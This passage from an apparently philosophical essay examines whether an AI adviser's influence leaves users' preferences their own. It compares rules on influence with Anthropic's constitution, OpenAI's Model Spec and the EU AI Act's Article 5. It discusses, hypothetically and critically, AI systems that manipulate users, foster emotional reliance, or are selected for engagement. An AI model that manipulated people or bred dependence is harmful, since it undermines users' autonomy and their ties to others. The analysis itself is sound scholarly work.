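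The rule also needs an exception for goals the person sets, since a smoker who asks for help quitting wants the system to aim at a particular result. Parents and teachers also try to instil particular values, and few people think they should stop, so the rule suits advising adults better than raising or teaching children.

Finally, influencers should not judge their own success. The physician who persuaded his wife that she was unstable was sincere, and he presumably took her quiet withdrawal as a sign that he was right. An auditor could ask who chose the measure of success, who holds the data and whether the developer published unwelcome results. A company could still follow the letter of the rule by hiring outside evaluators while choosing their questions and controlling what they see. The Claude study has a small version of this problem because Anthropic's own models did the classifying,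 although the researchers published findings that were awkward for the company.

### What developers and the law now require

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its models should behave, accepts users' reliance on Claude where they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This standard resembles Christman's test, since the reflection can be hypothetical. It also shares that test's main weakness here, because Nadia might endorse her reliance only after the adviser had changed her.

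Anthropic tells Claude not to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, which is close to the requirement that people respond to reasons. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is the disclosure rule, but Claude applies it to itself, so the rule would fail for a system whose training had made it comfortable with manipulation.

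Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and admits that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", the last of which an auditor needs. It also concedes in *Claude's new constitution*, the post announcing the constitution, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that talk of constitutions and virtues risks obscuring who has the power to shape the system's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Their criticism is directly relevant to the rule against judging oneself, since Anthropic writes the standard, trains the system to meet it and does much of the measurement.

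In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The section "No other objectives" forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer is that the free plan may well be enough. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section also rules out optimising for time on site that does not benefit the user.

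The section restricts the model's aims, while the rule against selecting for a result applies to how the company chooses among versions. A model with no aims could still be the version that users found hardest to leave. The section also allows a business to use the model to sell things. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs the assistant to steer customers towards its own products and not to mention competitors unprompted, and the assistant complies. The ban on manipulation still applies there, but OpenAI encourages rather than requires such businesses to follow some of its other commitments, including openness about the rules behind the model's behaviour.

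Other passages in the Spec correspond to different philosophical tests. The model may push back against a request that seems bad for the user but must respect her final decision. This rule protects her right to decide and does not require the model to check whether the decision is authentic. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the model should also assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. Like a substantive test, this default builds in particular values, but users can override it.

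OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm too many trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. Frequent requests can therefore satisfy a consent rule while making the consent less meaningful.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition of the Spec added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This supports the rule about outside opinions and helps users keep their ties to the people whose challenges Westlund's theory relies on. OpenAI has updated the Spec since, including in August 2026. Its summaries of those updates mention changes on teenagers and false premises but none to the rules on influence. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

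Unlike these documents, which are company promises, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is law. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and thereby materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

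Article 5's reference to informed decisions resembles a capacity test, and asking what the person would otherwise have decided requires a baseline, as Kanwal and Tran's condition does. The ban covers techniques that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so a company cannot escape it merely by saying that it intended no harm. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on Article 5 exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and treat persuasion as lawful when it is transparent and leaves people able to assess the information and choose freely.

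Much of what might happen to Nadia would fall outside Article 5. If her adviser gradually and openly persuaded her to let it run her life, a regulator would struggle to identify a deceptive technique, and might find no significant harm if the adviser ran her life well. The law targets harmful decisions, so it may not apply to a change in someone's values unless a harmful decision follows.

### Whether clean conduct makes a preference one's own

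One objection is that a preference can fail to be someone's own even when nobody misbehaved. The physician told his wife openly what he thought and why, and another doctor would probably have agreed with him. At most he broke the rule against judging his own success, yet she still lost confidence in her own judgement. The student's friend could raise the same doubt about the beauty treatments even if no particular advertiser had deceived her.

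Bad conduct can also produce a preference that is plainly the person's own. Suppose a man's sister lies to get him to his first choir rehearsal, and he goes on to love singing for thirty years. She should not have lied, but his love of singing is still his own.

These cases show that the rules of conduct do not test whether a preference is authentic. Defenders of the rules can accept this, because the rules settle what the influencer may claim. If Nadia's adviser manipulated her into wanting to rely on it, she still has the right to decide how much she relies on it, but the company cannot cite her wish to justify encouraging more reliance, just as the hypnotist could not cite the wish he implanted.

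The rules also make the philosophers' tests more useful, because they restrain anyone who might try to influence a person so that she passes. If Nadia's adviser has kept the rules and she says on reflection that she is happy to rely on it, her endorsement should count for roughly as much as her endorsement of a trusted friend. Her friends would still have to ask whether she can see the reasons against relying on it, and whether she trusts her own judgement.

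Sincerely following the rules does not guarantee that a system has little effect. The models that Rahman and colleagues told not to recommend anything still shifted people's priorities for a short time. A company that followed all five rules could unknowingly push millions of people toward the same preferences, so it would also need to compare what its users come to want with what other people want.
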